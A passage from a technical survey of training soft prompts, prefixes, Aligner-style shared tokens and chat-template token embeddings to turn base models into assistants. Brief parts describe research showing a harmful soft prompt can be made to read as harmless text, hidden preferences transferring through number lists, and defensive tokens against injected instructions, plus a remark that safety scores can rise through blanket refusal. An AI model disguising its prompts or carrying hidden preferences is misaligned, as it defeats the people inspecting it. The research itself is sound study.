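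How closely the student can match the teacher depends on the choice of teacher. If the teacher is the same model with a written prompt, P can match it exactly by copying that prompt, provided P is long enough. If the teacher is an instruct model and the student is a base model, the formula is the same, but the two models have different weights, and there may be no P that brings the divergence near zero. High scores in the first case are therefore not evidence about the second, which is harder.

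Distillation can also transfer unintended traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained 128 vectors on the resulting lists. The vectors picked up the animal preference, even though the lists contained only numbers.

The third kind of training signal is preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of them preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with a reference model. The frozen model without the soft prompt can serve as the reference, so no second copy of the model is needed. Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained 256 vectors this way on preference data selected to agree with a hidden prompt, and could reliably detect that prompt from the result. They wanted to find hidden influences in data, so their experiment shows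 that the training works, but not how good an assistant it would produce.

### Reading a trained soft prompt

The simplest way to interpret a soft prompt is to look up the vocabulary entry nearest to each vector. Lester and colleagues found that the nearest entries to a single vector were often related in meaning, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but that the sequence of entries across the prompt made little sense. For the conciseness prompt on Gemma, the nearest entries were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, and none was close to its vector.

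Even if the words nearest to P were readable, they would be weak evidence of what P does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) added a term to the loss that penalises the distance between P and the embeddings of a text they chose. They tried 62 irrelevant texts, including instructions for other tasks, on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large. On four of the five tasks, the words nearest to P overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less. A soft prompt that sorts film reviews by sentiment can thus read as an instruction to do something else, and an attacker could make a harmful prompt read as harmless text.

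Asking the model what the vectors mean works better, provided they were trained inside suitable text. When the Gemma prompt stood alone before the user's message, the model's descriptions of it were garbled, and one was just "Rewrite." A soft prompt trained to produce Spanish answers also made the model write its descriptions in Spanish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* fixed this by training the vectors inside short frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." The model then described them as "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish." Performance did not fall, as the share of the gap closed rose slightly from 97% to 99%.

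That evidence covers three target behaviours on one small instruct model. The third, which was harder, was a dramatic literary style produced by altering the model's activations rather than by a written instruction. Framed vectors closed 66% of the gap, and unframed vectors closed 76%. The descriptions of the framed vectors included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and the names of characters who do not exist.

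A small arithmetic test in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also suggests that context matters. The test used ten vectors trained to make a model add or multiply. When the model had to explain the vectors in isolation, it produced fragments of unrelated scripts. It usually named the right operation if a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. But its descriptions were least reliable for single-digit addition, which it solved 96% of the time, so a model can describe a prompt incorrectly even when the prompt works.

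A description can be tested by using it as a written prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts have the model recite its system prompt sentence by sentence, and keep the sentences that best predict the training data. They filter because the model otherwise often produces a generic sentence about being a helpful assistant. The filtered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and using it as a prompt induced the preference 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instruction. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text across a much wider range of tasks. Their translations retained on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Descriptions seem to work best when a behaviour has a short name, and being a good assistant in every respect has no short name that is also informative.

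### Moving a soft prompt to another model

A soft prompt's effect depends on the frozen layers it was trained with. If another model has a different width, the vectors don't fit. Even if the widths match, the two models have different embedding spaces. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, copied soft prompts for factual questions between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, two older models of equal width. Accuracy was about 0.1%, compared with 46% to 51% for prompts trained directly on the target model.

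Their alternative describes each vector by its similarity to 8,192 words in both models' vocabularies, then searches the new model's embedding space for a vector with the same pattern of similarities. Su and colleagues instead trained a small network to convert prompts from RoBERTa-large to the largest T5. The network was trained on one sentiment task and also worked on others, with 89.3% accuracy on one of them. The converted prompts did no better than random ones at judging how two sentences relate, so a converter for chat prompts would presumably need training on chat.

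*Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a user cannot share private data with the company that runs the model. The company compresses its model into a small one, and the user trains a soft prompt for the small model on the private data. The company then uses public data to train a new prompt for the large model, so that its predictions match both the small model's predictions and the change that the user's prompt made to them. The table gives accuracy on the full Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers; the compressed model has 2.

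| Task | No soft prompt | Copied unchanged | Transferred | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78.7% | 55.3% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Naming a film's director | 70.8% | 43.6% | 75.7% | 92.3% |
| Naming a film's genre | 51.3% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 89.4% |

Copying gave worse results than using no soft prompt in every case. Transfer recovered about 70% of the possible gain on sentiment, where the answer is a single label, but only about a quarter on the two tasks that require a written answer, and chat requires even more writing than those tasks.

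Soft prompts may transfer better between related models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raised the average detection score from 9.9 to 10.7. They had reached 14.7 on the original model. On the new model, they improved scores on 13 datasets and lowered them on 7, and they did better than their written descriptions on 18 of the 20. Even so, a developer who still has the training conversations will usually do better to train a new soft prompt whenever the model changes.

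## Prefix tuning and shared tokens in every layer

Prefix tuning stores trained keys and values for every layer, so, unlike a soft prompt, it doesn't rely on the frozen weights to carry its effect to later layers.

### How a prefix works and how to train one

In each layer, prefix tuning places m trained keys and m trained values in front of those computed from the text. The prefix has no queries and passes through no feed-forward network, so its entries in one layer don't depend on its entries in the layer below. The loss function is the same as for a soft prompt.

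Li and Liang developed the method on two older base models, GPT-2 and BART. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Five positions take about 250,000, less than 0.1% of the model's 345 million weights.

Training these numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller matrix, with 512 numbers per position, together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to 49,152 numbers. After training, they saved the network's output as the finished prefix and discarded the network. This probably helps because all the keys and values of a position come from the same 512 numbers, so a gradient step changes them together across layers. *On Zero-Initialized Attention* (Diep, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites related theoretical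 work, which found that trained prompts converge faster when they share structure. However, the network adds many parameters during training. Even a single matrix from 512 to 49,152 has 25 million entries, about 100 times as many as the finished five-position prefix.

The prefix's starting values mattered most when training data was scarce. Starting from the model's activations on real words worked far better than starting from random numbers, even if the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant". Relevant words such as "summarization" worked slightly better still.

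The main task was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two. In preliminary tests, GPT-2 and BART had failed at this kind of task when given a written instruction. GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 with a trained prefix and 68.2 with full fine-tuning on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written descriptions on a scale to 100. On a dataset with several categories of facts, the prefix scored 45.6 on categories absent from training, against 27.7 for full fine-tuning. It scored slightly lower than full fine-tuning on the categories seen in training (62.9 against 64.2). With GPT-2 Large, the prefix's lead on unseen categories was smaller (47.7 against 43.1).

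Prefix tuning did less well at summarising news articles, where BART scored 36.05 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, compared with 37.25 with full fine-tuning. The articles were about 17 times as long as the tables, and Li and Liang suggest that picking out an article's key content may be more complex. Chat is more like summarising than describing restaurants, at least in the length and variety of its inputs.

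### Training only the input embeddings

Li and Liang also tested how much the result depended on training activations in every layer. They compared this with training vectors only at the input, which is the same method as prompt tuning. The table gives BLEU scores on the restaurant task with GPT-2 Medium.

| Trained vectors | 1 position | 10 positions | 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the input only | 48.1 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
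| In every layer, between the table and the description | 67.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 |

The ordinary prefix, placed before the table, scored 69.7 with five positions. It can influence how the model processes the table, while vectors placed after the table affect only the text it generates.

A single position with access to every layer beat 20 input vectors by six points. Parameter count could explain part of the difference, since one such position has 49,152 parameters and 20 input vectors have 20,480. But doubling the input vectors from 10 to 20 brought no improvement, so parameter count probably isn't the whole explanation. Model size probably matters too, because GPT-2 Medium is small, and Lester and colleagues found that the disadvantage of input vectors on T5 shrank as the models grew. The gap of seven or eight points may therefore not carry over to a model with billions of parameters.

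*LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han et al., 2023) reports a more extreme case with RoBERTa-large. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the exact answer to a question in a passage, prompt tuning at the input got 1.2% right, compared with 88.5% for trained vectors in every layer and 88.9% for full fine-tuning. The 1.2% score looks more like failed training than a limit on what input vectors can express, but failed training is one of the practical risks of prompt tuning.

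### LLaMA-Adapter

LLaMA-Adapter uses layer-wise vectors to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. The base model, LLaMA 7B, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the top 30 layers ten trained vectors, which the layer's frozen matrices convert into keys and values. This requires 30 × 10 × 4,096, or about 1.2 million, trained numbers. Training the keys and values directly would require roughly twice as many, because here each key and its value come from the same vector.

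The method also changes how the model attends to the prefix. In each attention head (one of 32 parallel attention computations in a layer), the output becomes

Σ aⱼvⱼ + tanh(g) · Σ bᵢuᵢ,

where the vⱼ are the values of the text, the uᵢ are the values of the prefix, and g is a trained number called a gate. The weights aⱼ come from a softmax over the text alone and the bᵢ from a separate softmax over the prefix, so each set sums to one. Ordinary prefix tuning uses one softmax for both, and the prefix then takes the same proportion of attention away from every real token, whereas separate softmaxes leave the text's weights in that layer exactly as they were, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows. (*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) goes further and takes the prefix out of attention.)

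Every gate starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, as with LoRA. At the first step only the gates receive a gradient, because the prefix vectors are still multiplied by zero. The prefix vectors start to learn once the gates move away from zero. Starting at zero keeps these random vectors from adding a burst of noise early in training.

LLaMA-Adapter's training data came from Alpaca, a Stanford project that used GPT-3.5 to expand 175 human-written examples into 52,000 instructions with answers. Training took an hour on eight A100 processors, compared with an hour and a half for LoRA and three hours for full fine-tuning. When GPT-4 compared answers to 80 questions, LLaMA-Adapter won more often than it lost against each of the other two methods.

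Zhang and colleagues also ran four multiple-choice benchmarks, and Diep and colleagues later independently trained models with the same methods. Both teams used LLaMA 7B and Alpaca's data. The table gives the average over the four benchmarks and the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

| Method | Average, Zhang | Average, Diep | TruthfulQA, Zhang | TruthfulQA, Diep |
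|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 49.2 | 53.4 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| LoRA | 50.7 | 52.6 | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 52.2 | 52.8 | 40.4 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary attention, random start | not tested | 49.1 | not tested | 37.8 |

The two teams calculated one of the benchmarks differently, so their averages are not directly comparable. The rankings within each team's results can still be compared, and LLaMA-Adapter ranked first in the original tests but not in the retraining. Its original lead came largely from TruthfulQA, where it beat LoRA by 5.5 points. In the retraining it was slightly behind LoRA on TruthfulQA, and full fine-tuning had the best average. The three methods therefore seem about equal on these benchmarks. This doesn't show that they are equally good at chat, because choosing among printed answers doesn't test whether a model formats its replies correctly or stops when it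 should.

Diep and colleagues also passed the prefix through a small network shared between the layers, much as Li and Liang did, and this raised the average from 52.8 to 53.3. They report that their 13-billion-parameter version beats full fine-tuning by more than eight points, but the fully fine-tuned model in that comparison has only 7 billion parameters.

The zero-start gate matters less for instructions than the original paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many with pictures, using a version of the adapter that also accepts images. Accuracy was 83.85% with the gates and 40.77% with a random start, which is about as good as guessing. In the retraining on plain instructions, the gated version scored only 3.8 points higher than the random start, and only 0.6 points higher at 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on ScienceQA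 also depended heavily on the number of layers with prefixes, rising from 55.95% with 10 layers to 83.85% with 30, then falling slightly to 81.03% with all 32.

In the printed examples, the adapted model wrote working Python for the Fibonacci numbers and translated a sentence into Spanish. When told to act as a computer terminal and reply only with the terminal's output, it answered the command for showing the current folder with a full sentence, "The current working directory is /home/user/". LLaMA-I, an instruct model with 65 billion parameters, did no better, beginning with "Sure" and ending by asking whether the reply was helpful.

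### Aligner: one vector for all the layers

*Aligner* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the separate attention and the gates that start at zero, but replaces each layer's separate prefix with one set of vectors that all layers share. The smallest version uses one vector. Each layer applies its own frozen matrices to that vector, and each attention head has its own gate to set the strength of the result.

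The reported figure of about 5,000 parameters follows from the LLaMA-Adapter layout. One vector has 4,096 numbers, and one gate for each of the 32 heads in 30 layers adds 960, which makes 5,056.

| Method (7B model) | Vectors | Gates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner, one token | 4,096 | 960 | 5,056 |
| Aligner, ten tokens | 40,960 | 960 | 41,920 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 1,228,800 | 960 | 1,229,760 |

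The ten-token version has 41.9K parameters, which the paper's text rounds to 42K. The paper's table lists it as 4.19K, a misplaced decimal point that would make it smaller than the one-token version. The rank-8 LoRA described earlier has about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 830 times as many as one Aligner token.

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 2, a base model, on the Alpaca data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a LoRA version on 80 questions. In the adjusted win rate, a tie counts as half a win, so 0.5 means the two versions won equally often.

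| Base model | One token against LoRA | Ten tokens against LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.463 | 0.506 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.406 | 0.456 |

With only 80 questions, chance alone can easily move such a rate by five or six points. Neither version was clearly different from LoRA at 7B, but the one-token version was probably somewhat worse at 13B. The gap to LoRA also grew with model size, the opposite of what Lester and colleagues found for soft prompts on T5, although two model sizes and 80 questions are too few to establish a trend.

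Matching LoRA with only 5,056 trained parameters is still remarkable, but the comparison covers one dataset and gives little indication of how good either assistant was. It also lacks a written prompt as a baseline. URIAL brought Llama-2-7B close to its official chat version using a prompt and no training, so a page of text may do much of what Aligner's token does.

To improve safety, Zhou and colleagues trained Aligner with DPO on PKU-Beaver, a dataset of paired answers in which people marked the safer one. They report that it again performed comparably to LoRA. The experiment extends the method from imitating answers to learning from preferences. However, a model can also score higher on safety by refusing more requests of all kinds.

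The knowledge tests are less informative. MMLU is a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25%. The 7B model scored 25.55% in this setup before training. That score could hardly fall, so a stable score after training is poor evidence that the model kept its knowledge. The older LLaMA 7B scored between 33.8% and 37.1% in tests by Zhang and colleagues after training on the same instructions, which suggests that the setup partly explains the low score here.

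Aligner needed few trained parameters to learn style, but its handful of shared tokens did not match a larger number of trained parameters on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Zhou and colleagues plot the GSM8K scores without listing them. They base their main theoretical claim on the contrast between style and mathematics.

### A single token adds a constant

The one-token version of Aligner is simpler than its description in terms of attention suggests. Attention normally decides how to divide its weight among several positions. Here the prefix has its own softmax and contains one position, with some score s, so its weight is

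exp(s) / exp(s) = 1,

whatever s is. The query has no effect, and neither does the key. If p is the shared vector, a head with value matrix W_V and gate strength g adds g·W_V·p to its output. Summed over the heads of layer ℓ, the addition is

c_ℓ = Σ_h g_{ℓ,h} · W_O^{ℓ,h} · W_V^{ℓ,h} · p,

where W_O is the frozen matrix that combines the heads. Nothing in this expression depends on the text. Each layer adds the same vector c_ℓ at every position of every conversation.

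After training, a developer could compute the 30 vectors once, store them as constants and discard the token. The model would give the same answers without attending to an extra token. The effect on the output can still vary between questions, because each shift feeds into a feed-forward network and further layers that respond differently to different text. Maczan's disclaimer vector, which stood in for a chat template, was the same kind of shift, applied in the middle layers of an instruct model. Aligner trains such shifts in a base model.

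The argument doesn't apply to ten tokens, because the attention weights within the prefix then depend on the query. The added vector can therefore vary between positions, but only among mixtures of the ten values. The contribution of an ordinary one-position prefix also varies, because the prefix shares a softmax with the text.

Aligner shows that one trained vector can determine suitable shifts in 30 layers, with 960 gates to adjust them. It does not prove that one vector alone can turn a base model into an assistant. A soft prompt of one vector has no gates and enters only at the input layer. Zhou and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt tuning and got no meaningful responses. Their training settings may explain that failure, since prompt tuning is very sensitive to the learning rate, but their result is still evidence against input vectors.

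### Is form separate from knowledge?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a language model handles "form" and "knowledge" somewhat independently. Form is the manner of a response, such as the helpful style of an assistant, while knowledge includes reasoning. They argue that a few thousand numbers, shared across all the layers, are enough to change form, but mathematics needs more. If form and knowledge were entangled, one would expect them to need similar amounts of training.

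The argument requires that a small number of trained parameters can change form but not reasoning. Later experiments give good reason to doubt this.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of Aligner's constant shift in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained one vector per layer, added it at the end of the layer at every position, and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, trained parameters. This is more than Aligner has, because each layer gets its own vector, but about a thirtieth as many as the rank-8 LoRA.

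The model was also trained with reinforcement learning rather than by imitating written solutions. It generated several solutions to each problem, and training made the correct ones more probable. The table gives accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems after training on the same dataset.

| Model | Untrained | Constant vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
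| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

A constant shift in each layer thus came within seven points of full fine-tuning on every model. The jump from 1.1% to 70.4% is misleading because much of it may come from learning the answer format. A solution counted as correct only if its answer appeared inside a LaTeX command that draws a box, which a base model seldom produces unprompted. The instruct model's 21-point gain is better evidence, since that model already got two thirds of the problems right in the required format.

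On the harder MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.1% with constant vectors and 27.4% with full fine-tuning when trained on MATH itself. When trained only on GSM8K, it scored higher on MATH with constant vectors (22.8%) than with full fine-tuning (16.9%). Sinii and colleagues attribute such reversals to the small number of trained parameters, which leaves less room to overfit.

They also looked up which words lay closest to the trained vectors in the instruct model. Near the top of the network, these were connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "however". The layers above may alter the vectors, so the match is only suggestive. But it fits an objection to the claim. A language model reasons largely by writing out steps, so pushing it towards step-by-step writing changes both the form of the answer and its chance of being correct.

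*Label-free steering* (2026) extends this work to training without correct answers. Constant vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning all raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B well above its starting score of 56.0% on 500 MATH problems. The models trained on the same 500 problems, so these gains are weaker evidence of a general improvement in reasoning.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) examine the training signal in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, updates the model's weights, so it is not a constant shift, but it can use as few as one trained parameter. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating written solutions.

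| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model must absorb from each signal. Imitation trains the model to match every token of a written solution, including incidental wording, without showing which tokens matter. Reinforcement learning gives only a right-or-wrong mark for each attempt, which is at most one bit. A few numbers can store the useful information in those marks but not the solutions.

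Some of the 15-point gain in the table may be due to prompt and format. In a second set of results, with a different evaluation setup, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised its score to 91.8%. Scores on harder tests in that second set still rose considerably, with MATH500 going from 64.6% to 74.6%. Qwen models also needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. These caveats don't affect the comparison between the two training signals, which used the same model and test.

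Aligner's mathematics experiment trained the model to imitate written solutions. Its poor parameter efficiency there could therefore come from having to fit those solutions, and doesn't have to mean that the model separates form from reasoning. The number of parameters a behaviour needs seems to depend on how much the model must store to fit the training signal and how much of the behaviour it already has. Llama 2 needs few parameters to answer in the style of Alpaca because it has little to store and already has most of the behaviour. Solving school mathematics can also take few parameters if the model already has most of the skill and the training signal is a simple score.

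It remains plausible that training a few thousand parameters can bring out what a model can already do, including style and a good deal of reasoning, but can't add new abilities. Sinii and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that training amplifies skills the pretrained model already has, and none of these experiments shows a model learning a body of new facts through so few parameters.

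## Training only the embeddings of chat-template tokens

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the input embeddings of ChatML's two turn markers contain 8,192 numbers in total, fewer than most soft prompts. The template's role names and line breaks are ordinary tokens, so their embeddings can stay frozen with the rest of the model. Training only the two markers' embeddings is a variant of prompt tuning, except that the same vectors recur throughout the conversation and the model has to produce one of the markers to end its reply.

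### Adding the tokens and training their rows

A tokenizer that doesn't contain the markers cuts them into pieces, so the developer first adds them to the vocabulary. The embedding table then needs a row for each new entry, and each row needs starting values. After that, training has to change those rows and nothing else. Hugging Face's *Trainable Tokens* describes a tool for this last step, which belongs to PEFT, the company's library for training small parts of a model. In outline, the procedure is:

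```
add_tokens(tokenizer, [start_marker, end_marker])
enlarge_table(model, tokenizer)
ids = token_numbers(tokenizer, [start_marker, end_marker])
input_table[ids] = starting_values
config = TrainableTokensConfig(token_indices=ids)
model  = get_peft_model(model, config)    # only the rows in ids can change
```

The tool leaves the earlier steps to the developer, but a function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* does most of them. It copies a template and its special tokens from another tokenizer, enlarges the embedding table, sets the token at which generation stops, and returns the new tokens' IDs. By default, the trainable rows copy their starting values from the table, so the developer has to put any special values there beforehand.

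The loss is the same as for a soft prompt, and the backward pass again runs through every frozen layer down to the input. If xₜ is the input vector at position t, and a marker with row e occupies the set of positions T, then

∂L/∂e = Σ_{t ∈ T} ∂L/∂xₜ.

A conversation with eleven turns contributes up to eleven terms to the gradient of each marker's embedding, and that one embedding has to work at every position where the marker appears.

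Training a few rows of the embedding table instead of the whole table saves memory. Hugging Face puts the saving at about 4 GiB for Gemma 2 2B, which has a large table for its size. Its LoRA guide compares three ways to handle new tokens while LoRA trains the layers of Mistral 7B. Training six rows used 15,562 MB, and training the full table used about 16,500 MB. Applying LoRA to the table used 15,581 MB, but this method can also change the embeddings of ordinary words.

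The saved file can be tiny if it holds only the trained rows, but PEFT may save the entire enlarged embedding table as a precaution unless the developer turns this off. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 16 bits per number, two rows take about 16 kilobytes and the full table takes about 1.2 gigabytes.

### Soft prompts as vocabulary rows

An ordinary soft prompt can go into the table in the same way. For a prompt of m vectors, the developer adds m tokens, writes one vector into each new row, and puts the tokens at the front of every conversation. The table lookup returns exactly the matrix P, so the frozen layers receive the same input as before and compute the same output. This is convenient for serving software that accepts only token numbers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* stores its trained prompts this way when prompting the model to describe them.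 DefensiveTokens, which help an instruct model resist malicious instructions hidden in its input, are also new vocabulary rows.

Template tokens differ from a soft prompt in where they appear and how often. A conversation with a system message and n complete exchanges has 2n + 1 turns, each with a start and an end marker. After five exchanges, the two trained vectors occupy 22 positions throughout the conversation, whereas a ten-vector soft prompt still occupies ten positions at the front. The markers also don't lengthen the context, since the template already includes them.

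The first marker in a conversation acts like a one-vector soft prompt, but every later marker can attend to the text before it. For example, the marker that closes a user's turn can gather information about the question in the upper layers, and the reply can then attend to that position. In the image study, results were better with vectors between the picture and the question, which suggests that such positions are useful, though that model had already learned to follow instructions.

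ChatML opens system, user and assistant turns with the same marker, so one trained embedding has to work for all three, and only the role name after it, whose embedding is frozen, distinguishes them. The last token before a reply is a line break, which is also frozen, so the trained markers can influence the first word of the reply only through attention. A template with a separate marker for the assistant's turn would give training more freedom.

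### The end-of-turn token

The software writes the start markers into the conversation, along with the end markers of the user's turns. But the model itself has to produce the marker that ends its reply, and this depends on the marker's output row, u. If h is the top-layer vector after the last word of the reply, the probability of stopping is

p = exp(u·h) / (Z + exp(u·h)),

where Z is the sum of exp(score) over the n original tokens. (This ignores the other new marker, which can only lower p.)

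Suppose that a developer sets u to the average of the existing output rows, which is a common recommendation, and then trains only the input rows. Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a 2021 note by John Hewitt, proves that exp(u·h) is then at most Z/n for every possible h. The proof takes one step: u·h is the average of the existing scores, and the exponential of an average is never greater than the average of the exponentials. Hewitt uses this to show that adding a word barely disturbs the model. For an end marker, it has the unwelcome consequence that

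p ≤ 1/(n + 1).

With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the marker's probability stays below 0.0007% at every position, whatever the input rows contain. Over a 500-token reply, the model has less than a 0.4% chance of stopping at the marker. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model practically never stops there, because the marker's score is an average and can't exceed the highest score.

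The frozen output row also interferes with training. Each end marker in the training replies adds at least ln(n + 1), or about 11.9, to the loss. Training the input rows can't remove this penalty, but its gradient still changes them. A developer who trains only input rows should leave the new end marker out of the loss and stop generation another way, such as with the model's existing end-of-text token.

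A small random output row has a less predictable effect, because the new token's score is close to zero in every context and the result depends on the other tokens' scores. In some models those scores are all strongly negative, so the new token gets nearly all the probability. When Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to the smallest GPT-2, the model continued "Dogs are great because they are" with only those names. GPT-2 Large did not have this problem. *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary*, a discussion about the newer Gemma 2B, gives the same explanation. An untrained random row could therefore make a chatbot stop immediately or never stop.

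Some models avoid part of the difficulty because their tables are tied, so each token's input row and output row are the same vector. Hugging Face's LoRA guide lists what PEFT trains when the tables are tied and when they are not.

| Tables | What the developer specifies | What PEFT trains |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | Token numbers only | The shared rows |
| Untied | Token numbers only | Input rows only |
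| Untied | Token numbers for both tables | Input and output rows, separately |

The same line of code can therefore train a working end marker in one model but leave the marker's output row frozen in another. With untied tables, the input and output rows of both markers total 16,384 parameters, still fewer than a soft prompt of five vectors. With tied tables, the total stays at 8,192, but the end marker's single vector has to serve as both its input embedding and the output row used to decide when to stop.

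The same problem can occur in ordinary LoRA training. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?*, a user reports that when they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with LoRA, the new tokens' embeddings never changed and the model never generated those tokens. A reply recommends also training both the embedding table and the output layer. This is one person's report, but it matches what happens when the new tokens' rows stay frozen.

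Learning to stop looks fairly easy once the output row can change. The formula for p is equivalent to

p = σ(u·h − log Z),

where σ is the logistic function. For given input rows, u doesn't affect h or Z, so training u amounts to logistic regression: it fits a linear rule that separates finished replies from unfinished ones on the basis of h. That works if the frozen layers already represent whether a text is complete. They probably do in most base models, which have learned to produce an end-of-text token and usually stop without further training.

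A natural starting point is therefore a copy of the end-of-text row, which Forgather's *Add-Tokens Configuration* uses for ChatML's end marker. Copying the output row gives both tokens the same score, so they are equally likely. If the model would have ended the text with probability 0.6, each token now gets 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, for a total of 0.75. The software should stop at either one. Copying the input row is more questionable, because the text after an end-of-text token in pretraining usually belongs to an unrelated document, while the text after an end-of-turn marker continues the same conversation.

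Unlike a trained input row, a trained output row can affect text that contains no markers. Its score enters the softmax at every position, so it can take probability away from ordinary words. The software can prevent this by blocking the new tokens when the model isn't being used for chat.

### Starting values for the input rows

New input embeddings are also commonly initialized to the average of the existing ones. Hewitt added 100 frequent words to four small models and fine-tuned them for 500 steps. Three of the models improved faster when the new embeddings started from the average plus a little noise than when they started from small random values. The choice made no difference in GPT-2 Large. But the experiment trained whole models, and the random values hurt mainly through their effect on the output scores.

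In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive many new tokens for the items they recommend. They found that starting all of these tokens from the average embedding erases the distinctions between them, which fine-tuning then struggles to restore. Two template markers should be easier to separate because they occur in different places, but a developer can also give them different starting vectors.

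A base model already partly understands chats that label the turns in plain words, so those words could be used to initialise the markers. *Token Distillation* (2025) provides a suitable method. It runs the model on a text in its original wording and records the hidden states, the vectors inside the network. It then replaces several tokens with one new token and trains that token's embedding row to minimise the mean squared error between the new hidden states and the recorded ones. For chat, this could turn a label such as "User:" into a marker that the frozen layers process in much the same way. The method was designed for new words and supplies only the input row.

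If the base model has an instruct version, the marker rows could also be copied from that version. *DKL* (2026) reports that the embeddings that differ most between base and instruct models often belong to tokens introduced in instruction tuning, such as the instruction marker in Mistral's models. It copies the instruct model's embeddings, and its output table if separate, into the base model, then trains an adapter to add knowledge. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* similarly copies the input and output rows of every template token from a chat model into a version adapted to another language. Neither paper tests whether a frozen base model can chat with the copied rows. Instruction tuning changed the instruct model's layers along with those rows, so the base model's layers may respond to them differently.

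### New tokens in instruct models

Several experiments have trained new embedding rows on frozen instruct models. They show what such rows can control, but these models' weights have already been trained for assistant behaviour, which the original chat template triggers.

In *Single LLM, Multiple Roles*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained tokens that switch one model between six tasks. Their system, RoleRAG, answers questions using retrieved documents. Its modules split a question into simpler ones, decide whether each needs a search, answer it, summarise the documents, suggest further questions and compose the final answer. Each module has its own set of new tokens, placed after the input. With 30 tokens, each module has 122,880 trained parameters. The reported total of 0.86 million would fit seven such sets rather than six.

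Each module had between 25,654 and 65,823 training examples, taken from runs in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached a good final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the frozen model, RoleRAG answered 37.4% of questions exactly right on HotpotQA and 18.2% on MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining several facts. The best competing systems scored 34.9% and 12.1%.

Those figures compare whole systems, so some of the lead may come from the way RoleRAG divides the work. In a narrower test, replacing the trained question-splitting module with a prompt-based method lowered the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 49.17 to 39.98 on HotpotQA and from 27.30 to 13.31 on MuSiQue. Leaving out the splitting altogether gave 42.60 and 12.54, so the prompt-based method was of little use. The trained tokens apparently got the frozen model to write structured plans that written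 instructions did not reliably produce.

Ten tokens per module were enough to improve performance greatly. Performance was best with 30 or 40 tokens and declined with 50. Two template markers are far fewer tokens, but they recur. Each set of role tokens appears only once per request, which makes it more like a soft prompt at the end of the input than a chat template.

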